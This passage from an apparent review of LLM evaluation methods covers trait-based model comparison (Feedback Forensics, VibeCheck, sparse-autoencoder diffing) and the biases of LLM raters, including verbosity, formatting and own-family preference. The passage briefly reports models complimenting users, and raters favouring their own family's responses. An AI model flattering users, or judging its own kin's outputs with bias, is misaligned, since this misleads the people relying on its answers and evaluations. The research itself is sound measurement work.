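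The differences were close to the maximum the scale allows. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), a net share which means that the public version was more verbose in at most 1.5% of pairs. The Arena version also scored 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.94 for personal pronouns. Its score for conciseness was −0.75, so the gap between the two questions appears here as well.

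This is a good use of the method, because users had described the difference only informally, and ordinary benchmarks would have needed new responses from a model that nobody could run. But strength measures how consistently two models differ, not how much. A model whose responses were always 20 words longer would score 1.00 if the rater always noticed, the same as a model whose responses were always three times as long.

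### Newer models

The current version of the paper compares the Claude, GPT and Gemini families up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models raise ethical considerations at fairly similar rates, but their use of bold and italics differs markedly, both between families and between versions within a family. Gemini 2.5 Pro once stood out in how often it complimented the user, but the families have since converged to similar levels. The ChatGPT models changed more from version to version than the Claude or Gemini models did.

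A difference found in one version may therefore not last in later ones, and "Gemini flatters its users" would now be a poor summary of the Gemini family. Newer models still differ in style. When asked what HTTP stands for, several recent models all gave the right answer, but GPT-5.5's answer was very short, while a Claude model's was the longest. The Claude model and a Mistral model also used more bold text and emojis than the others.

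### Traits that people reward

The same trait judgments can show which traits people prefer. Findeis and colleagues compared the judgments with votes that Chatbot Arena visitors cast on 10,000 English conversations between June and August 2024. More structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16 and factual correctness at 0.11. Strength was negative for conciseness (−0.09) and an avoidant tone (−0.07).

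These numbers are much smaller than those for differences between models, as expected, because many things affect a vote. They also combine how often responses differ in a trait with how much that difference matters. The rater saw a difference in verbosity in 96% of pairs, and Findeis and colleagues report a kappa of 0.16, which means that the more verbose response won about 58% of the time. It saw a difference in factual correctness in only 30% of pairs, but there the kappa was 0.35, and the response it judged more correct won about 68% of the time. Verbosity has the higher strength because it varies in almost every pair, so its higher strength is not evidence that visitors cared more about length than about accuracy.

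Models' traits don't always match what voters reward. Grok 4 ended with a follow-up question much more often than GPT-4o (0.56), even though Arena voters slightly disfavored responses that did so (−0.03). GPT-5 was less verbose than GPT-4o, although voters tended to favor verbosity.

A second data set, MultiPref, shows how the reward for a trait depends on who is judging. For each of its 10,000 pairs, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo gave a preference, though the people varied from pair to pair. Findeis and colleagues split the human preferences into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, and calculated the strength for each. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.22 and 0.23 in the expert sets, 0.25 and 0.26 in the non-expert sets, and 0.29 with GPT-4 Turbo.

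The people and the language model favored much the same traits, but the language model favored them most strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts. Other explanations would also fit the numbers, such as experts paying more attention to qualities that the 40 traits don't cover. Findeis and colleagues also stress that a trait can correlate with winning without causing it. For example, a voter who always chose the most thorough answer would appear to reward verbosity.

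### What the scores depend on

Every score depends on the reference model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 have nearly the same verbosity score relative to GPT-4o, but one could still be consistently wordier than the other. If both nearly always write more than GPT-4o, the evaluator has to compare them directly to tell them apart. This problem gets worse as new models differ more from an old reference.

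The prompts matter just as much. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) split the Chatbot Arena votes by writing task. For songwriting, verbosity scored 0.20 and conciseness −0.12. For professional emails, verbosity scored −0.03 and conciseness 0.10, so the preference for longer responses disappeared. The results for refusals also reversed between data sets. In the Chatbot Arena data, a response that refused to answer lost about 88% of the time to one that didn't. In MultiPref, refusals won slightly more often than they lost, perhaps because MultiPref includes prompts from a data set about harmful requests, where refusing can be the right answer.

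The choice of rater can also affect the answers, even when the wording stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the Gemini models along with the others, so Findeis and colleagues tested whether it treated its own family differently. They found some effect, but not enough to change the broad trends. Clifford and colleagues had several language models apply the same written principles to the same pairs of responses. In cases where both models in a comparison judged that the principle applied, different models chose the same response 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. The 73% figure is probably pessimistic for a trait like "uses more emojis", because a language model generated the principles and many were vague.

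The rater also can't report differences in traits it isn't asked about. For example, OpenAI explained in 2026 that flawed personality training had made its models mention goblins excessively, and none of the 40 standard traits specifically covers that habit. Findeis and colleagues chose the traits from earlier research, online discussions and automatic searches for differences, and they describe the list as necessarily incomplete.

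Evaluators can add their own traits or generate some with *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Findeis used generated traits to compare reports about Hurricane Harvey that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had written from social media posts. In 60 pairs of reports on the same places, GPT-4o mini's emphasized the broader impact on the community more (strength 0.70), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's had a more dramatic tone (0.53). Neither trait is on the standard list, but an emergency agency choosing between the two models might well care about either difference.

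## Finding traits without a list in advance

A fixed list of traits can miss a habit such as OpenAI's models mentioning goblins. VibeCheck, a system by Dunlap and colleagues, doesn't need a list. A language model reads a sample of response pairs and proposes differences, and raters then check each proposal on many more pairs.

### Differences that nobody has named

A program can tell models apart without any description of how they differ. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model had written a given response. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

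The classifier remained accurate when Sun and colleagues restricted the length or formatting of responses. On four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were told to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were told to use plain text. With the five chat models, a classifier trained on responses whose words were in random order still reached 88.9%, so much of the difference lies in which words a model uses. Word choice doesn't explain all of it, because accuracy was 91.4% when another language model paraphrased the responses and 58.1% when it summarized them instead.

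Closely related models were harder to separate. The classifier was 59.8% accurate at distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. It did little better than chance at distinguishing responses from one model under different sampling settings, which suggests that the high accuracies reflect differences between the models rather than how they were sampled.

A classifier like this doesn't tell a developer what the differences are. A simpler one based on word counts gives some clues. "Certainly" and "such as" pointed to ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" to Claude. Sun and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare many response pairs and summarize its comparisons. It described ChatGPT's responses as detailed and in-depth, and Claude's as concise and direct. These descriptions need a separate test, because the classifier's accuracy would be just as high if they were wrong.

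### Proposing descriptions and checking them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed a way to find differences between any two collections of text without a list in advance. GPT-3 could take in only a little text at a time, so they showed it five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. They repeated this with different samples to get 60 candidate descriptions. They then drew 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and had a second model, the verifier, judge which text in each pair better fitted each description. The verifier saw each pair in both orders. The best descriptions were those for which it most often chose the text from the second collection.

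The benchmark was 54 pairs of collections for which people had already written a description. A system succeeded if any of its top five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as the human one. Without the verifier, a mid-sized GPT-3 succeeded on 7% of the pairs. Adding the verifier raised this to 31% with no change to the model making the proposals, so many of the early failures came from not picking out the good guesses from the bad ones. Training the proposing model for the task raised the success rate to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

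In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, so that the system would propose relevant differences. They also split each collection of texts in half. The system generated descriptions from one half, and people judged them on the other. A description's score is the share of texts in collection A that fit it, minus the share in collection B.

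If the texts are two models' responses to the same prompts, and each response either has the trait or doesn't, this score is the same as the net share. Pairs in which both responses have the trait add equally to both shares and cancel out:

$$P(\text{A has it}) - P(\text{B has it}) = P(\text{only A has it}) - P(\text{only B has it}).$$

The system produced 3,296 descriptions from 675 problems. Human checks were expensive, so Zhong and colleagues hand-picked 21 descriptions that looked relevant and likely to hold up, and 13 of them did. Across those 13, the language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human scores but tended to be too large. For example, the model estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's budget airline than in reviews of Air Canada itself, while people put the gap at 16 points. The model's judgment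 may not be the only cause, because its scores came from the same half of the data as the proposals, and this kind of reuse inflates scores.

### How VibeCheck works

Dunlap and colleagues adapted this approach to pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each trait written as an axis from low to high.

GPT-4o first reads 20 prompts with both models' responses, usually five prompts at a time, and lists the axes on which the responses differ in each batch. Different batches produce many near-duplicates, so the system groups axes with similar embeddings and has GPT-4o merge them, typically into ten or fewer. GPT-4o is instructed to avoid vague axes such as "content quality" and to treat emotional tone and empathy as a single axis. Combining tone and empathy keeps the list short but can hide a real difference, since a response can be empathetic in neutral language.

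Two raters, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, then judge every pair on every axis. Each rater sees the pair in both orders and scores it 1, 0 or −1, giving 0 if its answer changes with the order. The system averages the two scores and rounds halves away from zero. A pair counts for A if one rater picks A and the other calls a tie, but as a tie if the raters pick opposite sides. The separability score is the mean over all pairs, which equals the net share.

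The system then drops a trait if Cohen's kappa between the two raters is below 0.2, or if the net share is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. Both cutoffs are lenient. A kappa of 0.2 means the raters' agreement is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. In the smallest set of chat data, 278 pairs of responses to writing prompts, a net share of 0.05 is a lead of 14 pairs, which chance could easily produce.

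The last step looks for what the surviving traits have missed. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through the same S-shaped curve σ as in the Bradley–Terry formula, tries to tell from the trait scores which model wrote which response:

$$P(\text{first response is from A}) = \sigma(b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_k v_k).$$

Here $v_j$ is the pair's score on trait *j*, comparing the first response with the second, and the system fits the weights $w_j$ and the constant *b* to the data. GPT-4o then reads pairs that the regression got wrong, together with the current list of traits, and proposes traits that aren't on it. For example, if "enthusiasm" is already on the list, it might propose "use of exclamation points". Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds and found that after three to five, new traits no longer reduced the errors much.

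### Identifying the model and predicting the vote

VibeCheck's main test, in 2024, was on Llama-3-70B. Chatbot Arena's voters had rated the model about as highly as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard benchmarks. People suspected that its style was the reason. VibeCheck found that Llama's responses were friendlier and funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and said less about ethics. A word count supported another finding, with "I", "we" and "you" appearing three times as often in Llama's responses.

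Dunlap and colleagues then used the top ten traits to make predictions about new pairs of responses. They identified the model with about 80% accuracy and predicted the human vote with about 61%. For comparison, they had GPT-4o list ten common ways language models differ, without showing it any responses. Using that list, they identified the model with 72% accuracy and predicted the vote with 61%.

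VibeCheck's advantage in identifying the model came from repeating the search. After one round, its traits scored only 69%, worse than the predefined list.

The discovered traits described the differences between the models more fully than ten generic traits did, but they explained the voters' choices no better. Llama won half of these comparisons, so knowing which response was Llama's would predict the votes no better than chance. A trait can therefore be excellent for identifying Llama's responses and still be useless for predicting votes. Anyone who mainly wants to know what voters like may not need to search for new traits.

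Three other comparisons had no human votes, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the preferences. In each, one of the compared models won much more often than the other, which makes the accuracy of the preference predictions easy to misread. The last column of the table estimates how often you would be right if you used the traits only to guess which model wrote each response, then always picked the model that wins more often. This estimate assumes that mistakes about which model wrote a response are equally common in wins and losses.

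| Comparison | Preferences from | Favored model's win rate | Model identified | Preference predicted | Expected from identity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | People | 50% | 80% | 61% | 50% |
| News summaries: Command X and TNLG v2 | Raters | 71% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Math: GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B | Raters | 76% | 97% | 73% | 74% |
| Image captions: GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Raters | 80% | 99% | 89% | 79% |

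In the math comparison, Dunlap and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o and Llama had both answered correctly, to find out why GPT-4o still won 76% of the time. Llama put its steps under headings, took a more conversational tone and explained even trivial arithmetic at length. The regression linked winning to formal tone and mathematical notation, and losing to over-explanation. At one point the paper calls these results human preference, but both raters were models, and one of them was GPT-4o itself.

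The traits also predicted the raters' preferences no better than knowing which model wrote each answer would have. GPT-4o's answers almost always differed from Llama's in the same few ways, so each of those differences would correlate with winning, even if the raters ignored it. The raters may well dislike over-explanation, but these figures can't show it.

The captions give better evidence that the traits mattered to the raters, since 89% is well above 79%. GPT-4V wrote poetic captions that guessed at moods and personalities, while Gemini described what was there. However, the images were left out of the comparison to save money, so the raters could not check whether a caption was accurate.

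### What human readers noticed

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of people. In an earlier study, 200 annotators each read 100 to 200 questions with answers by humans and by GPT-3.5, and the researchers summarized the differences in ten points. VibeCheck was given the same kind of data, and its top ten traits matched eight of those points. In both lists, for example, GPT-3.5 was more formal, showed less emotion and cited fewer sources than the humans.

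Some of the matches between VibeCheck's traits and the annotators' points are loose. The annotators noted that GPT-3.5 refused questions outside its knowledge, but the closest trait was that it added disclaimers to its advice. Three traits (longer, more thorough and more comprehensive answers) match a single point from the annotators, so the merging step did not remove all the duplicates.

VibeCheck missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, and that it kept strictly to the question while people strayed onto related subjects. Dunlap and colleagues blame GPT-4o, which proposed the traits, because both points concern weaknesses of GPT models. The second miss is arguable, since one of the ten traits runs from strict focus on the topic to irrelevant context. The first is more serious because a made-up fact looks like any other sentence, and a model comparing two answers side by side won't detect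 it without the correct information.

### Reliability of the discovered traits

Running VibeCheck again on the same data can produce different traits and different results, which Dunlap and colleagues list among its limitations. A trait such as "uses more humor" appears in the results only if the raters found that difference in the pairs they judged, but it may be missing because GPT-4o didn't propose it in that run. When one model is much more accurate than the other, the proposals may also be mostly about accuracy and leave out style.

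Another problem is cost, because two raters each have to judge every pair twice on every trait. Cheap raters make this affordable, but they make mistakes. For example, when asked which way the parabola $x = ay^2$ opens if *a* is negative, GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama answered down, but GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answer as more technically accurate.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) argues that VibeCheck's outputs lack rigorous statistical validation. VibeCheck's filters are indeed fixed cutoffs that don't account for chance. The paper's system bases each proposed difference on a few prompts about one topic, then tests it on other prompts about that topic. A rater scores one response at a time and is not told which model wrote it. The significance test corrects for the number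 of proposed differences.

Many proposals fail this stricter test. A language model asked to find a difference will nearly always describe one, even when there is little to find. When Pope and colleagues compared a model before and after a narrow edit to its knowledge, an average of 41 of 135 proposals passed on one set of prompts. On the same prompts, 108 passed after a much larger change, retraining on another model's written reasoning.

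### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Proposals can also come from the internal state of a model that reads the responses, instead of from a language model's description of the pairs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert those activations into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the original. Each position in the new list is called a feature and tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A feature is active on a token if its number there is above zero.

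The same reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes every response, whichever model wrote it, so the method also works for models whose internals are secret. The reader model's autoencoder has 65,536 features. To label a feature, a language model compares ten passages where it is active with ten where it isn't and describes the difference.

To compare models, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of each model's responses in which a feature is active at least once. With two models, they subtract one share from the other. With more, they subtract the highest share among the other models from that of the target model:

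$$\text{gap}_i = f_i(\text{target}) - \max_{m \neq \text{target}} f_i(m).$$

A feature stands out only if the target model shows it more often than every other model. A language model condenses the 200 features with the largest gaps into at most ten descriptions, and an automatic rater checks every response against each description. The candidate traits come from the autoencoder, but the final figures still depend on a rater.

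On 1,000 chat prompts, the rater found that Grok 4 ended with an open offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the closest of nine other models. Findeis and colleagues similarly found that Grok 4 asked follow-up questions far more often than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. The method also found oddities that no one would have listed in advance. For example, LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B to handle images, added stray remarks about "everybody" or "nobody" to its answers.

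Jiang and colleagues compared how many tokens the autoencoder method and two other methods used to produce their descriptions. The other two are based on VibeCheck's discovery step, in which a language model lists the differences for every prompt and then summarizes or clusters them. For the comparisons among ten models, the autoencoder method used 3.5 million tokens, and the others used 25 million and 28 million. For LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, it used 0.7 million, and the others used 1.7 million and 1.3 million. The autoencoder method saves more tokens as the number of models grows because the features of a response can be reused in every comparison. These figures exclude the rater's checks, which all three methods need.

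Using more tokens did not always produce different findings, and neither did using the autoencoder. The clustering method also found Grok 4's offers of further help, with the same gap of 46 points. When Jiang and colleagues compared one model with many, the autoencoder's descriptions passed the rater's check more often and applied to more of the target model's responses. When they compared only two models, its pass rate was similar and its coverage was similar or slightly worse. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), by another group, tested the two approaches directly and found them comparable overall, with different strengths. Not all newer tools use autoencoders. StringSight has a language model extract behaviors from responses, then clusters the behaviors and compares how common they are in each model.

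An autoencoder's features are also a fixed list in a sense, though a very long one that no person wrote. They depend on the text used to train it, so the list may have no feature for a habit that was rare in that text. A feature also records only whether something is present, so it can show that a response contains slang but not which of two slangy responses is more casual. And because a feature counts if it is active even once, a longer response has more chances to show any given feature, so a wordy model can seem to have more of almost every trait.

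## What a rater's verdicts show about the rater

The methods described so far use a rater's outputs as evidence about the models it compares. On the skeptical view, a verdict is at least as much evidence about the rater. Raters make mistakes and have biases, but even a perfectly consistent rater with sensible preferences would leave the models' traits undetermined, because each verdict depends on two unknowns, how the responses differ and how much weight the rater gives each difference.

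### Why a win rate doesn't identify a trait

Let $d_k$ be the amount by which response A shows more of trait *k* than response B, which is negative if B shows more. Let $w_k$ be the weight the rater gives that trait, positive if it rewards the trait and negative if it penalizes it. A simple model of the verdict is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_K d_K),$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula and *b* is any fixed leaning toward A that the traits don't explain.

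The weights and the differences affect the verdicts only through their products. As a simple example, suppose *b* is zero, length is the only trait that affects the rater's choice, and A wins 60% of pairs. The sum is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

| A's length compared with B's | Rater's weight per 100 extra words | Product | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer | +0.405 | 0.405 | 60% |
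| 200 words longer | +0.203 | 0.405 | 60% |
| 100 words shorter | −0.405 | 0.405 | 60% |

If a rater prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, A could be the longer model with a rater that likes length, or the shorter model with a rater that dislikes it. More verdicts would only give a more precise estimate of the product of the length gap and the weight the rater gives to length. Variation in the gap from pair to pair doesn't settle which explanation is right, because reversing the sign of every gap and of the weight leaves every prediction unchanged. A might also win because it is more accurate, with a rater that is indifferent to length.

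In some real data sets, the winner is usually the more verbose response, and in others it is usually the less verbose one. Cao and colleagues checked how often the more verbose response was the labeled winner in 17 public data sets. It won 79% of the time in Nectar, whose labels are AI preferences, and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks.

Adding more models and more raters doesn't remove the ambiguity. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each rater *k* its own parameter $\gamma_k$, which says how strongly its verdicts follow the gap between two models' scores:

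$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers model } i \text{ to model } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

They prove that multiplying every score by any nonzero number and dividing every $\gamma_k$ by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A negative number would reverse the whole ranking, and Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring every $\gamma_k$ to be positive.

Assuming that every rater prefers responses with higher scores is sensible if the scores stand for quality, since few raters systematically prefer the worse response. If the scores stand for length, it means assuming that every rater likes long responses. The verdicts of two raters with opposite tastes would show that they differ, but not which one likes long responses.

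To separate a difference between the models from the weight the rater gives it, an evaluator needs to measure one of them using something other than ordinary verdicts. A word count gives the difference in length, and a trait judgment can give the difference in formality. Testing the rater on pairs that differ in a known way gives the weight. A faithful rationale would also help, because if the rater prefers A for being more concise, the rationale shows both that A is more concise and that the rater favors concision.

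### How much raters' weights differ

If all raters gave each trait roughly the same weight, an evaluator could estimate the weights once and use them to interpret any rater's verdicts. Cao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with JudgeProfile, which collects verdicts and trait judgments separately. They took 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and had 21 raters judge each pair on 87 traits, from verbosity and humor to factual accuracy. The raters judged each trait in a separate request and saw every pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests. A judgment counted only if the rater picked the same response in both orders.

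The main analysis covers 19 raters, which form 171 pairs. When two raters chose the same winner, their trait judgments matched in 91.9% of the comparisons where both had a stable answer, not much more than the 85.9% for raters that chose different winners. Random choices would match 50% of the time. If raters disagreed over the winner mainly because they judged the responses' traits differently, you would expect a much larger gap.

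Cao and colleagues estimated each rater's weights by fitting the logistic formula above to that rater's own verdicts and trait judgments. The formula predicted 82% of verdicts that it hadn't been fitted to. Each rater's weights were also reproducible. When the researchers split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the reliability of the weights was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect. But the average correlation between different raters' weights was only 0.609. A simulation in which all the raters had identical weights gave an average correlation of 0.944, so estimation error explains little of the difference between raters.

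The raters' weights might still have differed because each rater's weights were fitted to its own trait judgments. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced every rater's trait judgments with the majority's and fitted the weights again. The correlation between raters was still only 0.575, and the formula predicted verdicts about as well as before. With these shared judgments, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer. Gemma 3 27B, from the same developer, gave more weight to empathy than to a correct answer. The weights on verbosity varied 3.57 times as much between raters as estimation error would produce.

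In another test, when two raters had stable answers on at least 20 of the same traits and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one trait. Some of the 14.5% may come from traits without a stable answer, or from how much the responses differed on a trait, since a trait judgment records only which response has more of it.

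Raters differ in their trait judgments as well as their weights, and both differences affect their verdicts. When Cao and colleagues replaced each rater's weights with those of one other rater, the formula's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they replaced the trait judgments instead, it fell to 73.9%. They caution that the two replacements aren't equally large changes, so the figures don't measure how much each factor contributes.

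These results favor trait judgments over verdicts as evidence for claims about traits. An evaluator who infers that model A is wordier because it wins more often has to assume how much weight the rater gives verbosity, and that weight varies widely between raters. These raters usually agree when asked directly which response is more verbose, at least when their answers are stable.

### Where the agreement on traits is weak

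The 85.9% agreement figure leaves out a lot of data. The two excluded raters, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, picked the second response about 80% of the time, whichever response that was. Including them lowers agreement to 83.6%. The requirement for stable answers affects the figure far more. When two raters chose different winners, both had a stable answer in only 22% of the possible trait comparisons. If a single answer is enough, agreement falls to 69.5%.

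The requirement also makes trait judgments look better relative to verdicts, because Cao and colleagues collected each verdict in only one order. With one answer for each, raters agreed on 76.7% of verdicts and 76.5% of trait judgments. When "no clear answer" counts as a third possible answer, agreement is lower for stable trait judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.43) than for verdicts (0.49). Raters evidently often disagree about whether two responses differ in a trait.

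Because the net share keeps ties in the denominator, it depends on how often a rater sees a difference. Two raters could agree that A is more formal in every pair where both see a difference, but have net shares of 0.20 and 0.50 because one sees a difference more often. Stable trait judgments are therefore better evidence for the direction of a difference than for its size.

Agreement also varies by trait. The table's second column gives the agreement between raters on all pairs, and the third gives it only for pairs where they chose different winners. The last column shows how often both raters had a stable answer for those pairs.

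| Trait | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, different winners | Both answers stable, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% | 51.7% |
| Humor | 95.1% | 94.7% | 5.7% |
| Enthusiasm | 93.3% | 92.7% | 22.9% |
| Formality | 89.8% | 86.8% | 22.1% |
| Conciseness | 82.5% | 82.7% | 40.8% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 71.9% | 29.6% |
| Correctness of final answer | 91.4% | 66.4% | 11.4% |
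| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% | 16.1% |

Raters agree about verbosity and humor almost equally often whether or not they chose the same winner. Their agreement about correctness is 25 percentage points lower when they chose different winners. One reason is that correctness has a large weight in most raters' verdicts, so raters who choose different winners tend to disagree about which answer is right. A rater that likes a response overall could also be more inclined to call it correct. These figures can't separate the two explanations, but in either case judgments of correctness are much more closely related to the verdict than judgments of verbosity are.

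The lower agreement on conciseness fits the results from Feedback Forensics, where "more verbose" and "more concise" didn't behave as opposites. Raters seem to agree more on what "verbose" means than on what "concise" means.

Cao and colleagues also had seven people compare 23 response pairs. The people agreed on 62.1% of the overall choices and 92.3% of the trait judgments. Models had disagreed on most of these pairs, and each pair had only two or three selected traits, so the study shows that people can agree more on traits than on overall choices, but not how common this is. The 21 automatic raters include no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they are right, since they could all share an error.

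### Two measurements of verbosity bias

One way to learn how much weight a rater gives a feature is to test it on pairs that differ in a known way. The two studies of verbosity bias mentioned earlier seem to contradict each other, since *Judging the Judges* found large effects and *Reliability without Validity* found almost none. All five raters in the first study are also among the 21 in the second, so the choice of raters can't explain the difference.

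| Rater | Preference for longer response in *Judging the Judges* | Correlation of length and verdict in *Reliability without Validity* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

*Judging the Judges* tested raters for length bias on 50 pairs of responses. For each pair, a language model wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and a more elaborate version with no new facts (178 words on average). An unbiased rater should call these a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the rater preferred the longer response, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. The score uses actual length because the version meant to be longer was shorter in 16 pairs. Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence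 that it prefers shorter responses.

A rater might prefer longer responses because they are usually more complete. To check that raters could recognize completeness, the study cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five raters preferred the full version at least 88% of the time, so all of them rewarded useful detail. Llama and the Gemini models also rewarded padding, but GPT-4o and Claude did not.

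*Reliability without Validity* calculated the correlation between each rater's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses. It used 2,391 ordinary response pairs from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of two-part questions. The largest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o mini. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, so none of these values is distinguishable from zero.

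The two measures show different things. In the constructed pairs, the responses differ in little except length, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. In ordinary pairs, one response is often clearly better, and length rarely changes the outcome. Suppose that a longer response gets a bonus of 0.4 on the scale inside σ. If two responses are otherwise equal, being the longer one rather than the shorter one raises a response's win rate from 40% to 60%. If a response has an advantage of 3 on the same scale, being longer raises its win rate only from 93% to 97%.

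A correlation also combines the rater's preference for length with the quality of the responses. A rater that favors length could show no correlation if longer responses tended to be worse, and an unbiased rater would show a positive one if they tended to be better. Longer answers are often fuller, so it is surprising that all 21 values are so close to zero, and the measurement would be worth repeating with quality held fixed. *Reliability without Validity* cautions that its result comes from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length, and doesn't claim that verbosity bias has disappeared.

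A rater's instructions affect its verbosity bias. When *Judging the Judges* asked raters to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score on the padded pairs went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that combined this reasoning with scores on several criteria raised them further, to +0.28 and +0.14. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a bias measured under one prompt applies under another. When two models are close in quality, the results from padded pairs are probably the better guide, because small preferences decide more of the verdicts.

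Formatting can have an even larger effect than length. *Judging the Judges* also compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. On the same scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who read 30 of these pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so there was no clear human preference to match. Since models differ greatly in how much bold text they use, a rater like Gemini 2.5 Pro could favor a model largely for its formatting.

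### Raters that favor their own family

A rater may also give extra credit to responses from its own model family. This is hard to measure because a rater that often prefers its own family's responses may be right that they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem is and how to correct for it.

The raters and the responses came from four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A rater from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No rater judged its own responses, because those from its family came from a model of a different size. Each comparison split one point between the two responses, and a family's support from a rater is its average share of that point.

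Comparing a rater's support for its own family with its support for the other three mostly measures the quality of the family's responses rather than the rater's bias. Qwen looks heavily biased by this measure and Yi looks unbiased, but Qwen also had the strongest responses of the four and Yi the weakest, according to their Bradley–Terry scores. Across the four families, the measure has a correlation of 0.95 with those scores.

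Awuni and colleagues instead keep the responses fixed and change the rater. They ask whether the Qwen rater supports Qwen's responses more than the other three raters do. If Qwen's responses are good, all four raters should support them, so taking the difference between raters removes that shared support.

| Family of the responses | Support from own family's rater | Average support from the other three raters | Corrected difference | Uncorrected difference |
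|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The corrected differences, calculated from unrounded figures, range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7. Yi's preference for its own family is as large as Qwen's, but the weakness of Yi's responses hid it.

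The algebra shows why the correction works. Let the support that rater *j* gives family *c* be

$$P(j, c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + q_c + h_{jc},$$

where $q_c$ is the family's general strength and $h_{jc}$ is any extra support from that particular rater. Both average to zero across the four families, and $h_{jc}$ also averages to zero across the raters. For family *f*, the uncorrected difference then equals $\tfrac{4}{3}(q_f + h_{ff})$, while the corrected one equals $\tfrac{4}{3}h_{ff}$, without the strength term.

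The correction compares raters with one another, so it can't detect a preference that all four share. It also can't rule out that a rater identifies a real merit in its own family's responses that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues checked this second possibility with 248 pairs for which two people had agreed on a label. Adding that label to the statistical model didn't reduce the estimated effect of family. The two people had agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they labeled, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

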